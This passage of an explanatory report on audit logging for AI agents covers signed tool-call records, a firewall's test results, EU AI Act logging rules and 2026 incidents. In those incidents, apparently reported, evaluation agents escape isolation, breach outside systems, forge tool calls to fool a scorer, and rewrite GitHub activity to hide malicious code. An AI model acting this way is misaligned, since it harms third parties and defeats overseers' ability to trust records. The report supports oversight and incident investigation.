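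A recorder can also sign an entry that is already false. If an agent deceives the harness about which command it ran, the harness will sign the wrong command. An adapter creates a milder version of this problem, because a signature on a normalised event also covers any mistakes in the adapter's translation. The harness should therefore sign the raw payload first, and the adapter should refer to that signed payload.

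### Recording calls before they run

A program that has to approve each tool call is in a good position to log it. Aegis, a firewall for agents, sits between the model's tool request and the code that executes it. It extracts the text from the call's arguments, looks for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Its log contains the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, in signed and chained entries.

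Nian and colleagues report the following measurements. Like implicit execution tracing, Aegis is their group's own tool.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks blocked before they took effect | 48 of 48 |
| False alarms on harmless calls | 1.2% of 500 |
| Median delay per call | 8.3 ms |
| Delay that 95% of calls stayed within | 14.7 ms |
| Delay that 99% of calls stayed within | 23.1 ms |

The delay is small compared with a model call, which takes one to 30 seconds. Even in a run with 200 tool calls, it would add only about two seconds.

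The false alarms matter more. At a rate of 1.2 per cent, a run with 200 harmless calls would produce two or three on average, and if they occur independently, the chance of at least one would be about 91 per cent. Someone would have to deal with those calls, and people who see many false alarms may start approving everything.

The firewall stopped all 48 attacks, but they were a curated set, so it may not do as well against new ones. Even with a random sample of attacks, a firewall that misses one in 17 would have about a 5 per cent chance of stopping all 48. The results show that the approach is practical, but 48 attacks are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

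Aegis can log only what passes through it, so it does not record searches that a provider runs. For each call, it records the component that made the call and the session the call belonged to, but not the full chain of delegation that led to it.

### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and check how it operates in use. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, but an ordinary purchasing agent would not normally count.

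The Act sets a minimum list of fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The developer of a hiring agent has to work out which fields serve the Act's purposes, so two lawful hiring agents could keep logs that can be used to settle different questions.

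Article 19 requires the provider of an AI system to keep the system's automatically generated logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, which may not be the company that runs the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

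Articles 19 and 26 require a party to keep only the logs under its control. Suppose a software firm builds a hiring agent on another company's model and sells it to an employer. The employer may control the record of who approved a rejection, and the software firm may control the log of tool calls. If the model company's servers record a hidden step, neither of them controls that record, so neither article requires them to keep it. None of the three articles prescribes hash chains or signatures.

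These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for hiring systems and other listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

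### Keeping logs without keeping everything

Long retention helps when a problem is discovered late. But a hiring agent's log contains CVs, addresses and perhaps remarks about health, which become more of a liability the longer the company keeps them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, under which an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs for its purpose. They suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but don't establish which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

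For some purposes, it works well to log a hash of an email instead of its text, which the company stores separately. When the company deletes the text after six months, the chain remains valid because it covers only the hash. If the recipient later produces a copy, an auditor can hash it and compare the result with the logged hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* uses hashes this way for the arguments of tool calls.

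The method has two drawbacks. First, somebody could recover a short value, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matches. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random value before hashing and deleting that value together with the text. Second, once every copy of the text is gone, nobody can determine whether a rule about its content was followed, and this has no technical remedy.

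A sensible compromise is to keep the time, actor, tool and decision for each action longer than the content. The company should also stop routine deletion as soon as it receives a complaint. This protects most of the people whose data passed through the system, but it loses evidence for complaints that arrive after the content has been deleted.

### The Hugging Face incident

Several investigations in the summer of 2026 tested how useful agent records were. OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit software flaws. The agents got around the controls that isolated them, communicated with one another and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

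OpenAI published a technical report with the history of its own alerts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | A second alert leads responders to a compromised internal service, which OpenAI takes offline. |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
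| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert, with no visible link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI compares its findings with Hugging Face's and identifies the link. |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in, and 23 days from the alert of 27 June, to connect the break-in with its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its responders had already found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of this. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding rather than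 on research runs like these.

The link came from two sets of records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. These matches are stronger evidence than either company's log alone because the two companies had collected their records separately.

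Hugging Face wrote its own technical account. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. Hugging Face's servers could record what the agents did there, but the agents' assignments and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

#### An outside investigation with the company's data

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

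OpenAI supplied all the data, set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI made no redactions important to METR's conclusions.

The choice of transcripts changed what METR could conclude. OpenAI first provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could infer little from these about how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for contact with the board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

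METR then checked the transcripts against the board by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, however, so the collection contained a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. With a sample of 100, the margin of error around that figure is roughly six percentage points. The check would also miss any agent that acted without posting a message.

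The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget. METR estimated them itself and compared its estimates with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Without these estimates, METR would have struggled to establish which agent had influenced which.

#### Could the transcripts be trusted?

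The agents had a motive to tamper with their transcripts, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. METR found deliberately falsified tool calls in over 7 per cent of the transcripts, about 90 in all. The cases it found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better forgeries, since a successful one might leave no sign in the transcript.

OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR read. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the question remains open.

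The copy of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed old messages, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly stored a hash of the board somewhere the agents couldn't reach, METR could have checked whether the messages that existed at the time of each hash were later changed.

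#### Context, responsibility and motive

OpenAI analysed ExploitGym's 898 tasks and found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from this group. Someone reading only one transcript could easily miss that the agent's task might have been impossible.

One agent in the group organised much of the work by sending assignments to other agents, who passed parts of them on. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator. A log that recorded only which agent took each action would not have shown the coordinator's role.

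The two reports interpret the motive for the attack differently, even though the record was unusually rich. OpenAI writes that the models tried to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR, which had access to the agents' unedited written reasoning, concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

METR couldn't test its interpretation on the model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated that model. The transcripts were also far too long to read in full, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. METR tried to check their work but thinks further errors are likely.

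The investigation also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that an investigation covering such causes could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's review of old transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs.

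The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic identified all three incidents the next day. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence of those early cases.

Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, knew that a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity, so they could not have complained to Anthropic or asked it to preserve its logs.

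Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it had set no limits on where they could look for the target. Anthropic could read the reasoning the models wrote during the runs. In all four runs against one organisation, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. In another incident, a different model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

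Anthropic held the transcripts, reviewed them and published the result, so outsiders have to rely on its account for now. It planned to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. It was also discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

### An alert from the network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

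The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI discovered them on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from a recorder outside the agent, and AISI then used the transcripts to find out what the agent had done. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran, and believes such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner.

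Some of the evidence was on GitHub, which hosted the software project. When somebody publicly challenged the agent's proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity there to make it look harmless. An investigator who relied only on the edited version could have been misled.

AISI could establish what the agents did but is still unsure what they believed, including when an agent understood that its actions affected the real world. It describes the evidence so far as mixed. AISI is also checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

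To judge whether the agents broke a particular rule, an auditor needs the instructions and permissions that applied during the run as well as the list of actions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people, but GitHub confirmed that some of their actions violated its terms of service.

### Who holds which record

Investigators usually need records from more than one of the following parties.

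| Party | Records it may hold | Records it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, full reasoning, provider-run tools and other internal steps | Direct records of client-run tools and of effects on other systems |
| Deployer | Harness log, approvals, and logs from its own machines and network | Full reasoning and hidden steps |
| Affected third party | Activity on its own systems, including the accounts used | The agent's instructions and reasoning, and often the name of its operator |

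OpenAI and Anthropic were each the provider and the deployer in their own incidents, so their investigators could read the agents' full reasoning. The company with the purchasing agent would have to ask its provider for that reasoning.

AISI was closer to an ordinary deployer, because it was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It could detect the incident from its own network, but it worked with both companies to investigate further and with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

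A party that holds part of a record may not know that someone else holds another part. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, while the two organisations Anthropic contacted learned of the activity from Anthropic. In both cases, a clue in one party's records led to relevant evidence in another's. Shared identifiers make it easier to match records between parties. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the complete record.

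Retention periods also have to overlap. If a dispute over the purchasing agent's missing page fetch arose after three months, and the provider and the news site had both deleted their logs after 30 days, the company could not find out whether the page had been opened, even if its own trace was intact.
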